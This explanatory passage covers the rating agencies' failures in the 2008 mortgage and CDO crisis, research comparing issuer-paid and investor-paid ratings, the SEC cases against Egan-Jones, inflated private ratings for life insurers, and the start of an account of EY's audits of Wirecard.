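To rate a pool of mortgages, the agencies used the lender's data on each loan: the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the type of loan and the location. Darcy notes in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis* that the agencies did not verify the private information they received from issuers. An auditor at least asks a client's bank to confirm the balance, but the rating agencies did not ask employers to confirm borrowers' stated salaries.

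This mattered more each year because lenders were also checking less. The share of subprime borrowers who could not verify their employment, income or other credit details rose from 28.5% in 2001 to nearly 51% in 2006, according to figures Darcy cites. Only 52% of the loans in the Goldman deal had full documentation. The agencies' models could penalize loans with missing paperwork, but they could not identify which borrowers had lied.

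CDO analysts knew even less about the mortgages, because they usually started from the ratings of the bonds in the pool. The agencies' mistakes in rating those bonds therefore carried over into their CDO ratings. In 2001 Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings, asked for data on the individual loans behind one CDO. An S&P executive, Richard Gugliada, replied by email that any such request was "TOTALLY UNREASONABLE!!!" and that Raiter's group had to produce an estimate anyway. Raiter gave the email to Congress in 2008.

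The other crucial input was a forecast of house prices. While prices were rising, a borrower who could not pay could sell the house or refinance, so even bad loans produced few defaults. A model fitted to those years would treat the loans as safer than they were. According to Robert Rodriguez, who ran the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, Fitch's staff said on a call in March 2007 that their model assumed prices would keep rising by a few percent a year, and that it would break down completely if they fell 1% or 2% a year for a long period. National house prices eventually fell by more than a quarter.

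The agencies had noticed that loans were getting worse. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, the chief executive of Moody's defended the agency by pointing out that it had steadily raised its loss forecasts for subprime pools between 2003 and 2006 and demanded more protection for each grade. By 2006, more than half the mortgages in a pool would have had to default, with poor recoveries, before the AAA bonds lost money. The eventual losses showed that this defence is stronger for the original mortgage bonds than for CDOs.

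### What the official inquiries found

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission spent ten months examining the three agencies and produced the first detailed official account. SEC (2008) found that none of the agencies had comprehensive written procedures for rating subprime mortgage securities or CDOs. The agencies did not always record why they had departed from their models or who had taken part in a decision. They were also less thorough in monitoring existing ratings than in producing new ones.

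At two agencies, the number of CDO analysts had not kept pace with the number of deals, according to the trade press article *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*. Two agencies had also issued some ratings before resolving questions raised in the analysis. The SEC's examinations also uncovered the message about cows. In that exchange, as quoted by CFO, the analyst complained that the firm's model did not capture "half" of the deal's risk. The SEC did not name the agency, but HousingWire identified it as S&P, citing a press report on an earlier draft of the SEC's report.

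S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang thought this was an accurate account of the documents, because the SEC had searched more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. But a search of analysts' emails will not reveal much about why they overruled a model if they did not write down their reasons.

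Senate investigators found more direct evidence of commercial pressure. Exhibits published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee include a May 2004 S&P email that reads, "We just lost a huge Mizuho RMBS [residential mortgage-backed securities] deal to Moody's". That August, an employee arranged a meeting about changing the criteria for some CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), often called the Levin-Coburn report, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed the inaccurate ratings on the drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, poor models and too few staff.

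Banks could apply so much pressure because so few of them arranged these deals. SEC economists found that 11 banks had arranged 92% of the 368 CDOs they examined. The reputation argument depends on the idea that no single client matters much to an agency. That was plausible for corporate bonds, where each of several thousand companies brought a little business. But an agency that was too strict with a large investment bank could lose a steady stream of deals, and the emails suggest that S&P's staff knew this.

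The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009, concluded in January 2011 that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies. It concentrated on Moody's, which gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's did not have a model designed for subprime loans until late 2006, after it had rated almost 19,000 subprime securities. The commission split along party lines, but three of the four dissenters also counted failures in credit rating among the essential causes of the crisis.

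Managers at Moody's told its directors in a confidential presentation in October 2007 that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since issuers wanted high ratings and investors did not want downgrades. Investors also had reason to welcome generous ratings, because rules limited many of them to highly rated bonds and an AAA CDO paid more interest than an AAA corporate bond.

### Ratings beyond the model

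An agency can use a flawed model in good faith, so a better test of the agencies' conduct is whether they followed their own models. Griffin and Tang could test this because they obtained data on 916 CDOs from one of the three big agencies, including the largest AAA tranche that the agency's main model would support for each CDO. Their own simple simulation gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.82, so outsiders could approximate the model's results.

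Under the rating agency's model, an average of about 63% of each CDO qualified for an AAA rating, but the agency rated 75.5% AAA. It had adjusted the AAA share upward in 84% of cases, with the largest adjustments where the model's result was lowest. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the AAA share was 42.6% under the model and 69.4% in the agency's ratings. The agency made almost no adjustment in the highest fifth, so pools of very different quality ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

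The agencies had always said that a committee, not a model, decides the rating. Griffin and Tang found that the committees' adjustments were not explained by features that might reasonably earn credit, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses. They also found that CDOs with larger adjustments later had worse downgrades. If the committees had used valuable information that the model lacked, the adjusted deals should have done no worse than the others.

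The final version, Griffin and Tang (2012), reports a second lapse. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA, one grade lower. Together, the two lapses left the average AAA tranche with only enough protection for a BBB rating, near the bottom of investment grade. These findings rule out the defence that the analysts simply reported a faulty model's output, but they cover only one agency and cannot establish anybody's motives.

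Even so, following the model strictly would not have protected the AAA tranches of CDOs built from mortgage bonds. On average, the model allowed 63% of a CDO to be rated AAA, which left 37% to absorb losses first, and the typical mortgage CDO lost far more than that.

### Downgrades, prices and losses

In July 2007 the agencies started to downgrade mortgage securities in bulk. Moody's cut 399 subprime bonds on July 10, and S&P cut 498 two days later. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that these mass downgrades made the value of mortgage securities plummet and destroyed the market for trading them. Benmelech and Dlugosz report in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that Moody's had downgraded 36,346 tranches of all kinds by the end of 2008, nearly a third of them originally AAA. Senator Carl Levin told a hearing in 2010 that more than 90% of the AAA subprime securities issued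 in 2006 and 2007 had fallen to junk.

A downgrade is only a new opinion, and an agency embarrassed by its earlier ratings may become too pessimistic. Market prices give another measure of the securities' quality. Pagano and Volpin report that the value of AAA mortgage securities, judged by the cost of insuring them against default, fell by 70% between January 2007 and December 2008. An index of BBB subprime bonds from 2007 fell from about 98 cents on the dollar to 5.

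Prices in a panic reflect more than expected losses. Many holders had borrowed to buy the bonds and had to sell when lenders wanted their money back. Potential buyers could not tell which bonds were bad, partly because a letter grade had replaced the details of the loans. Coval and colleagues add that an AAA tranche of a large pool is especially likely to fail during a national slump, because pooling evens out the effect of isolated defaults and leaves only the risk that many loans default together. A corporate bond with the same chance of default may fail in a good year, when its owner can bear the loss more easily. The rating measures how likely a default is but not whether it will come in a slump, so two AAA bonds could be worth very different amounts.

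The third measure is how much cash investors eventually lost. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig traced the payments on mortgage securities issued without a government guarantee. The NBER's summary of their work, *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, reports total losses of under $350 billion up to the end of 2013, about 6.5% of the securities' pre-crisis value. The AAA securities lost 2.3% on average, and the subprime ones lost less than the rest. An investor who bought an average AAA mortgage bond and never sold it got nearly all the money back, even if the agencies had cut the bond to junk.

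This doesn't quite clear the agencies. Fitch's historical figures, which Coval and colleagues reproduce, put an AAA corporate bond's chance of defaulting within ten years at 0.19%. If investors recover half their money in a default, the expected loss is about 0.1%. The AAA mortgage bonds lost 2.3%, more than twenty times as much, which would be normal for a bond rated BBB or slightly lower. But Fitch's figures average over good times and bad, and these bonds went through the worst housing crash since the 1930s. Very low interest rates and government help for borrowers, however, probably limited the losses by keeping some homeowners from defaulting. Ospina and Uhlig judged that the AAA ratings had been only modestly wrong.

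The record for CDOs is far worse. Larry Cordell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia estimated in 2011 that CDOs built from mortgage and similar securities would lose about $420 billion of the $641 billion invested in them, or 65%. That estimated loss is more than the total loss on the mortgage bonds. Some CDOs held bets on bonds rather than the bonds themselves, which allowed several CDOs to lose money on the same bad tranche.

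CDOs did so much worse because of the tranches they bought. Suppose 20 mortgage deals each have a BBB tranche that absorbs losses between 4% and 5% of the pool, and a CDO buys all 20. The CDO loses nothing if every pool loses 4%, but if every pool loses 5%, all 20 tranches are worthless, and so is the CDO's own AAA tranche. The AAA tranches of the original deals lose nothing in either case, because they are protected against the first 20% of losses. The CDO was safe only if some pools did well while others did badly. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that 70% of the assets in an average CDO of this type were residential mortgage securities and another 19% were pieces of other housing CDOs. About three-quarters of the underlying mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006.

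The same agencies also rated CDOs backed by corporate loans, which were divided into tranches in the same way as mortgage CDOs. They downgraded some of these too, but S&P has recorded no default on any American tranche of this type that it originally rated AAA. Loans to companies in many industries are less likely to fail together than mortgages from the same two years. The agencies' main error was therefore in estimating mortgage risk and correlation, not in tranching itself.

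Banks and insurers had concentrated their own bets on the worst of these securities. By October 2008, mortgage CDOs had forced write-downs of $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG and $26 billion at Merrill Lynch. Falling prices hurt firms like these long before the final losses came. AIG had insured CDOs against default, and its contracts required it to hand over cash as their prices and its own credit rating fell. It ran out of cash in September 2008, and the government rescued it.

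### The free-speech defence and the settlements

Before the crisis, investors had little chance of winning a lawsuit against a rating agency. The agencies described their ratings as opinions on matters of public interest, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much as it protects newspaper editorials. All three agencies had rated Enron investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy, but in 2005 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a claim against them, partly on free-speech grounds. Pagano and Volpin note that regulation was much more lenient with rating agencies than with auditors, although both had the same conflict of interest.

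Regulators had little power over the rating agencies. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) puts the SEC's lack of oversight first among the reasons for the failure. In 2006, Congress gave the SEC authority to register and examine the agencies, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations pointed out that the same law barred the SEC from regulating how they produced their ratings.

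The free-speech defence was weaker for complex securities, because the agencies had helped shape the deals and had often shown the ratings only to selected buyers. In 2009 a federal judge in New York, Shira Scheindlin, rejected the defence for notes sold privately to a group of investors that included Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. In 2012 she let part of the case go to trial, citing the cows message, and the parties settled the next year. In Australia, 13 local councils that had lost most of their money on AAA-rated notes won a judgment against S&P in 2012. The judge held that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes that rating.

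The US Department of Justice sued S&P for $5 billion in February 2013 under a 1989 law against frauds that affect banks. It accused S&P of lying when it told investors that its ratings were objective and independent. S&P asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that these statements were "puffery", vague boasts that no reasonable investor would rely on, but the judge rejected that argument.

S&P settled with the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia in February 2015 for $1.375 billion. It did not admit breaking the law, but it signed a statement of facts acknowledging that its executives had delayed updates to the CDO model partly because of the effect on its business with issuers, confirming what the 2004 emails suggest. S&P paid another $125 million to CalPERS, a California pension fund that had bought AAA notes backed partly by subprime mortgages.

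Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for almost $864 million. It acknowledged that it had rated some AAA securities by a more lenient standard than the one it had published, and had not disclosed the change. Griffin and Tang had found a similar gap between an agency's published and actual standards. S&P settled more than seven years after the mass downgrades began and Moody's more than nine, and neither agency lost its licence. Andersen had gone out of business within a year of Enron's bankruptcy, but companies needed ratings and had only three large agencies to choose from.

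### What Dodd-Frank changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 was meant to make ratings less important and rating agencies easier to punish. It required federal regulators to replace the credit ratings in their rules with other measures of risk, which they did over several years. State insurance regulators, whom the Act did not cover, still use ratings to decide how much capital insurers need.

The Act also made it easier for investors to sue. A plaintiff can now proceed by showing strong grounds to believe that an agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts behind a rating, or to get them verified by someone independent of the issuer. This addresses the agencies' habit of accepting loan data without checking it. If an issuer hires an outside firm to check the loans, that firm must certify its work to the agencies, and its findings must become public.

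Another provision, meant to make rating agencies liable for errors in their ratings, failed at once. An accountant whose opinion appears in a prospectus can be liable for errors in it, but the SEC had exempted rating agencies until Congress abolished the exemption. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Because SEC rules required ratings in prospectuses for securities backed by loans, public sales of those securities stopped. Within days the SEC promised not to enforce the requirement, and in November 2010 it extended the promise indefinitely. The agencies avoided liability because their refusal had shut down the market.

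The SEC now has an Office of Credit Ratings, which must examine every registered agency each year, and agencies must keep sales staff away from rating decisions. The SEC still may not tell an agency how to rate a bond, but it can punish one that misleads investors about its methods. In January 2015 S&P agreed to pay $77 million to settle with the SEC and two states over ratings of commercial mortgage securities in 2011. According to the SEC, within a year of the Dodd-Frank Act S&P had loosened its calculations to win back business while publishing figures that implied a stricter method.

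Congress did not stop issuers from paying for their own ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a public board, rather than the issuing bank, would have chosen the agency to rate each new deal. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the amendment with an order for the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in December 2012 but did not adopt the plan, and issuers continued to choose and pay the agencies that rated their securities.

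## Ratings paid for by issuers and by investors compared

The Franken amendment was based on the premise that issuers got inflated ratings because they chose and paid the agency. Researchers have tested this by comparing the ratings of similar bonds when different parties paid for the rating, or when some issuers were worth more to the agency than others.

### When S&P started charging issuers

Moody's began charging companies for bond ratings in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. For four years the two leading agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before it switched, then rose to match them. A change in the economy can't easily explain this, because it would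 have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

The rise in S&P's ratings averaged about a fifth of a category. It cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. According to the published version by Jiang and colleagues (2012), S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater. These were bonds that probably brought in higher fees, or weaker bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

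Higher ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after Moody's and S&P began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that charged investors. A company that pays for a rating may be more willing to show the agency private information, and a weak company with good news has the most reason to do so. That could explain the rise among weaker bonds, though it is a less natural explanation for the rise among bonds with high fees. The 1974 switch is good evidence that charging issuers raised ratings a little, but it does not show how much of the rise was a mistake.

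### Comparisons with investor-paid agencies

Egan-Jones, a small agency in Pennsylvania, kept the older model and earned most of its money from investors' subscriptions. In 2011 the economists Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared its ratings with S&P's ratings of the same companies. S&P was more generous when it had more business to win or lose. Its ratings were more favourable for companies with a lot of short-term debt, which must soon borrow again, and for companies that had given S&P a smaller share of their past rating work. If S&P were just more lenient overall, it should have been about equally lenient with every company. But the comparison uses Egan-Jones's ratings as a neutral benchmark, and later research gives reasons to doubt that they were neutral.

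Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. Afterward, S&P's ratings followed credit risk more closely and its rating changes carried more information. Xia's explanation was that a rival opinion made S&P more worried about its reputation. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and may have chosen ones that investors and S&P were already starting to watch more carefully.

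Jess and Kimberly Cornaggia compared Rapid Ratings, another subscriber-paid agency, with Moody's and found that Rapid Ratings was timelier and more accurate. Moody's is slower partly by choice, because it tries to avoid frequent rating changes that would force investors to trade. The finding on accuracy is the opposite of the 1970s evidence. The agencies and the decades were different, so who pays is clearly not the only thing that determines how good a rating is.

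### Favours to large clients

Issuers paid for almost all ratings of mortgage securities, so researchers had to compare issuers with one another. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) examined whether the agencies favoured the largest issuers. It used data on securities issued between 2000 and 2006, including initial yields for more than 65,000 tranches and price histories for about 9,300. The ten largest issuers sold between 55% and 68% of the deals each year.

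If a grade means the same thing for every issuer, investors should demand about the same interest on all tranches with that grade. During the boom of 2004–2006 they demanded about 0.15 percentage points more from large issuers, on top of an average spread of 1.47 points. The difference was not significant in quieter years. By April 2009 the large issuers' boom-year tranches had fallen in price about 10% further than similar tranches from small issuers.

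Investors had therefore noticed the problem and charged for it, at least in part. The average tranche had an expected life of 5.6 years, over which an extra 0.15 percentage points a year adds up to less than 1%. That would fairly compensate investors for an extra 10% loss in a crash if they thought the chance of a crash was about one in twelve. An investor who believed this could buy the tranche at a discount, but bank regulators still treated its AAA rating like any other.

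The study measures what investors believed, which is indirect evidence of what the agencies did. The six largest issuers of 2006, including Countrywide, Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual, all failed in the crisis, and investors may have distrusted their loans for reasons unrelated to the agencies' fees. When He and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between issuers, the result for yields still held, but the result for prices held only for tranches below AAA.

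They also found signs of ratings shopping. Nobody can observe it directly, because issuers need not disclose the opinions they turned down. An issuer that drops the harshest opinions ends up with fewer ratings, though, and investors demanded spreads about 9% higher on non-AAA tranches with one rating, and about 4% higher on those with two, than on those with three. Large issuers' tranches were more likely to have a single rating. When several agencies rated a tranche in the boom years, they disagreed 14% of the time for large issuers and 21% for small ones, as one would expect if large issuers discarded dissenting opinions more often.

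Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, measured an issuer's value to an agency more directly, by how much rating business the two did together. Bank of America gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two agencies about the same amount. If agencies favour good customers, S&P should be more generous than Fitch to Bank of America but not to Royal Bank of Scotland. Comparisons like this remove the effect of issuer traits, such as skill or reputation, that would influence both agencies' ratings.

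The study's main sample covered 672 deals, 620 of them European, and 1,404 pairs of a deal and an agency. The study converted each deal's mix of grades into the interest spread those grades normally carried, and controlled for late loan payments and the deal's protection against losses. A one-standard-deviation increase in shared business was associated with a rating 41% better than average on this scale. All three big agencies showed the pattern. It was stronger for complicated deals, where an outsider would have found leniency harder to detect, and in the boom years, when the agencies had less reason to fear defaults.

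Causation could also run the other way. Issuers will take more deals to the agency whose methods happen to suit them, which would produce the same correlation even if no analyst favoured a client. Ratings would still be too high, but a rule separating analysts from sales staff would not lower them.

### Competition from Fitch

Around 2000, Fitch grew into a serious third agency for corporate bonds, providing some of the competition that many critics of Moody's and S&P had wanted. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, measured the effect using differences in Fitch's market share between industries and over time. Where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well.

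DeAngelo's inequality suggests that this happened because a new rival makes clients easier to lose and a good reputation less profitable. However, Fitch's market share did not vary at random in Becker and Milbourn's study, and Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways. Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues argued in 2015 that the link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings disappeared after they accounted for unobserved differences between industries.

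Even so, S&P's ratings seem to have improved in Xia's study, when an agency paid by investors started covering the same companies, whereas they seem to have deteriorated when the new agency competed for the same issuers' fees. John Coffee's *Ratings Reform* concludes that more competition would probably make ratings inflation worse as long as issuers pay.

### The case that the agencies believed their ratings

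In *Why Did Rating Agencies Do Such a Bad Job Rating Subprime Securities?*, Claire Hill, a law professor who had interviewed people in the business, argues that payment by issuers may have been necessary for such bad ratings but was not sufficient. Issuers also paid for corporate ratings, yet the share of investment-grade corporate debt rated AAA fell from 25% in 1979 to 6.2% by 2001. If the agencies had been selling AAAs, Hill reasons, they would have sold more of them to companies. Ratings from an agency known for selling its grades would also soon become worthless.

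In her account, the agencies "drank the Kool-Aid", meaning they convinced themselves that the deals worked. Sophisticated investors made the same mistake about house prices. The fees gave analysts a reason to look for ways to reach the rating the bank wanted, and after a few good years of subprime data, they believed they had found one.

The shortage of corporate AAAs is weaker evidence than it looks. Hill herself notes that many companies preferred to borrow more and accept a lower grade, whereas banks designed mortgage securities to get an AAA. Her example of constant proportion debt obligations, which were bets on the creditworthiness of hundreds of companies, also supports both sides of the argument. Moody's rated the first of these AAA in 2006, partly because of a coding error that may have raised the grade by up to four notches (steps on the rating scale, such as from A to A−). The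 error seems to have been honest, but when Moody's managers found it, they did not tell investors, and the next deals still got an AAA. Fitch, which nobody had hired to rate the product, had said that its own models put it barely above junk.

Shared optimism should raise every issuer's ratings, so it cannot explain why issuers who brought the agencies more business got higher ones. But the favouritism that researchers have measured is far too small to explain the collapse of CDOs. Most likely, faulty assumptions caused most of the error, and the fees made the agencies slow to question those assumptions. If so, changing who paid would have helped, though probably not enough to prevent the CDO losses.

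### What goes wrong when investors pay

The oldest problem with the investor-pays model is free-riding. When subscribers share ratings with people who have not paid, the agency has less reason to do expensive research. Bush adds in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that charging issuers gave the agencies access to private information.

Investors also have an interest in the rating, since those who hold a bond don't want it downgraded and those who have bet against it do. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li asked business students to act as rating analysts and gave them all the output of a rating model. Students gave higher ratings if they had learned that an important client owned the company's securities, and lower ones if the client had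 bet against them. The bias was smaller when they were told that the company's other investors were sophisticated. Professionals, unlike students, have careers and licences to lose, so they might resist the bias better, or they might feel more pressure from a real client.

Egan-Jones's record suggests that the effect extends beyond students. Bonsall and colleagues (2024), in *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings*, found that when more of the agency's clients held a company's securities, its ratings of that company were more optimistic and less accurate, and it was slower to downgrade them. Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Such upgrades suit investors whose rules limit them to highly rated bonds.

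The SEC has sanctioned Egan-Jones twice. In January 2013 Egan-Jones settled charges that it had lied when it registered to rate government and asset-backed securities. It had claimed 200 such ratings and experience going back to 1995, but according to the SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars* (2013), it had not issued any before it applied. The SEC also found that Egan-Jones had falsely denied knowing whether its subscribers had bet for or against particular securities. Sean Egan, its founder and main analyst, had received this information at least three times.

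The second case shows how a client can influence a rating. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Egan-Jones Ratings Company and Sean Egan* (2022), a client waiting for a private rating of a property deal in July 2019 threatened to take its business away if the rating did not arrive by 5 p.m. Half an hour before the deadline, a senior analyst on the rating committee refused to vote because she lacked information she considered essential. Egan replaced her, chaired the committee himself, and approved a rating of BBB+ at 5:21.

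The client wanted a higher rating and told the analyst, "Surely you jest." It sent no supporting evidence, although Egan-Jones's policy was to ask for some. Egan had the analyst develop a new rating tool and convened another committee with a new second member. The analyst recommended BBB+ again, but the committee approved A−. Another client provided 13.9% of the agency's revenue in 2017. SEC rules forbid an agency to keep issuing ratings for a client that provides 10% or more of its revenue, but Egan-Jones issued at least 39 more for that client the next year.

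Norris McLaughlin's *Rate the Conflicts* reports that Egan-Jones paid a $1.7 million penalty and Egan paid $300,000, without admitting the findings, and that the firm agreed to keep Egan out of its rating decisions. Later that year the SEC (2022) charged S&P under the same group of rules because its sales staff had pressed its analysts over a mortgage deal in 2017. The two agencies had different business models, but in both cases the people who dealt with a client influenced, or tried to influence, the people who rated its deal.

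### Private ratings for life insurers

The large new market for private letter ratings is a further test of the investor-pays model. An agency shows these ratings only to the party that pays for them and a few others. American life insurers held about $46 billion of privately rated securities in 2018 and $481 billion, roughly 12% of their bonds, in 2025. Small and mid-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use, according to SEC figures in the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025).

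Insurers want high ratings on the bonds they hold because these ratings lower their capital requirements. State regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), generally accept the rating of any recognised agency. Until 2021 an insurer needed $390,000 of capital for $100 million of bonds rated anywhere from AAA to A−. Under the scale introduced that year, it needs $160,000 for AAA bonds and $1.02 million for A− bonds. The reform was supposed to stop insurers from buying the riskiest bonds in each broad category, but it also made every notch in a bond's rating more valuable to them.

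Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that the insurers whose existing bonds became most expensive to hold under the new rules then bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. To check whether the private ratings were generous, they compared bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter. Capital charges were about 1.9 percentage points lower on the privately rated ones. Privately rated bonds also paid nearly one percentage point more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. After correcting for the generous ratings, Gschossmann and colleagues estimated that the reform reduced the risk in insurers' portfolios by only about half as much as the official measure suggested.

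A higher yield may compensate the buyer for a bond that is hard to sell, which a rating does not claim to measure. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago study, therefore looked at actual defaults between 2020 and 2025. Privately rated bonds defaulted more often than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, by about half a percentage point. This gap is equivalent to ratings being inflated by one notch, or by three notches among investment-grade bonds alone. The difficulty of selling the bonds accounted for a substantial part of the extra yield. The period included no long recession, so the estimates may change when one comes. But investors paid for these ratings, and that did not make them want accurate ones. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, similarly argues that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably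 distorted them across the industry more than the choice of who pays.

Regulators at the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office examined 109 securities that moved to private ratings in 2023 and found that the agencies' grades were on average 2.74 notches higher than their own, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The gap was 3.01 notches at smaller agencies and 1.9 at larger ones. KBRA objected that the office had looked at only 109 securities when insurers held 8,152 with private ratings. The sample probably overstates the typical gap, because insurers had most reason to replace the office's assessment when an agency would give them a better one. The NAIC withdrew the report in May 2025, after the agencies quarrelled over it.

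The concern has persisted since the report. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned that commercial pressure on smaller agencies could "lead to inflated assessments of creditworthiness", as quoted in *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025). Columbia Business School's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) announced a study by Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi, which found private ratings more inflated and less accurate than public ones. According to Institutional Investor, the study estimated that life insurers might need up to $4.5 billion more capital a year. The study reached that figure by assuming that every private rating is two notches too high, although the evidence of inflation was much stronger for some grades than for others.

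The NAIC now requires insurers to file a report explaining each private rating, but it acknowledged that "a very large number" of ratings had arrived without one at the end of the previous year (NAIC, 2025). It has also given its valuation office the power to challenge ratings it considers unreasonable. This power was due to take effect in January 2026, but the NAIC has delayed it, according to KBRA's *Private Credit*. The office will be able to set aside a rating only if its own assessment differs by at least three notches, so a rating two notches too generous would stand. In September 2026 the NAIC was preparing further checks on the ratings and valuation of insurers' $1.2 trillion of private credit, according to *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026).

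## EY's audits of Wirecard

Wirecard, a company based near Munich, processed card payments for online shops. In 2018 its value peaked at €24 billion and it replaced Commerzbank in the DAX, Germany's main share index. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency a few days later. The German arm of EY (Ernst & Young), one of the four largest audit firms, had given Wirecard's accounts unqualified (clean) opinions for close to a decade.

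Under German law, the supervisory board, a body of outsiders that oversees a company's managers, proposes an auditor and the shareholders elect it. Wirecard still paid EY's fees, as Enron had paid Andersen's, and Wirecard's managers supplied most of the evidence that EY saw.

Much of what outsiders know about the audits comes from a German parliamentary inquiry, which appointed Martin Wambach, a partner at the audit firm Rödl & Partner, to examine EY's working papers. His team's findings are in Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), usually called the Wambach report. The team had a month and concentrated on the audits for 2014 to 2016. It treated any check EY had not documented as not done, and it did not judge the audits as a whole. Rödl & Partner is also a smaller competitor of EY. But the report quotes EY's files at length, so readers can judge many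 of the findings themselves. The inquiry's members went to court to have the full text published and lost, according to City A.M.'s *German MPs fail in bid to publish 'dynamite' report*. The newspaper Handelsblatt published it in November 2021.

### The partner business and the escrow accounts

When somebody pays an online shop by card, a bank called an acquirer collects the money from the card network and passes it on to the shop, minus a fee. If the shop goes bust without delivering the goods, the acquirer has to refund the customer. Wirecard owned an acquiring bank, but it said it sent some shops to outside partners, chiefly Al Alam in Dubai, PayEasy in the Philippines and Senjo in Singapore. Its bank had no licence in some of the shops' home countries. Other shops sold pornography or gambling, and Wirecard could have lost its Visa licence by handling too many of those.

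EY's files contain a simple example of the accounting. A shop pays a fee of 5, and the partner keeps 2 for processing the payment and owes Wirecard 3. Wirecard recorded revenue of 5 and costs of 2, although it could receive no more than 3. It left most of its share with the partners as security, because it had promised to cover their losses on refunds. The faster the business grew, the more security the partners required, so Wirecard could report rising profits while receiving very little money. From 2015, a trustee in Singapore supposedly held much of this security for Wirecard in escrow accounts.

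According to EY's papers, the partners never drew on the security between 2011 and 2018. Rödl & Partner saw no economic reason for the security, because the partners already held back part of the shops' money and paid Wirecard's commission six to nine months late. The partner business was also more profitable than Wirecard's own acquiring bank, although Wirecard did less of the work.

On paper, this business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profits, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*. Wirecard's insolvency administrator later concluded that the business had probably never existed.

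Prosecutors accuse Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, and two other former managers of taking part in the fraud. Braun denies it and says that Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, who fled in June 2020, deceived him (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess in München*, 2026). In September 2026 the trial judges called Braun's claim to be a victim baseless (Rhein-Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess*, 2026). Their verdict is still due, on January 14, 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings (LKZ, *Wirecard*, 2026). Whether Braun is guilty makes little difference to the case against EY, because even if the business was real and others stole the proceeds, as he has argued, the money was not in the accounts where EY accepted that it was.

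### How an auditor confirms a bank balance

Confirming a bank balance is one of the simplest jobs in an audit. The auditor writes to the bank at an address it has looked up itself, not one the client supplied. The client signs an authorisation, because a bank may not discuss a customer's account without consent. The bank then reports the balance and any loans or restrictions on the account straight to the auditor, so the client has no chance to alter the reply.

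If a confirmation request goes unanswered, the auditor asks again and looks for other evidence. If managers refuse to let the auditor send the request, ISA 505, the international standard on confirmations, requires the auditor to ask why and consider whether the refusal suggests fraud. An auditor who still can't get enough evidence about a large balance must qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

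An escrow account complicates an audit because the bank's customer is the trustee rather than Wirecard. The trustee can say that he holds money for Wirecard, but only the bank can independently confirm that the money is there, so an auditor needs to hear from both.

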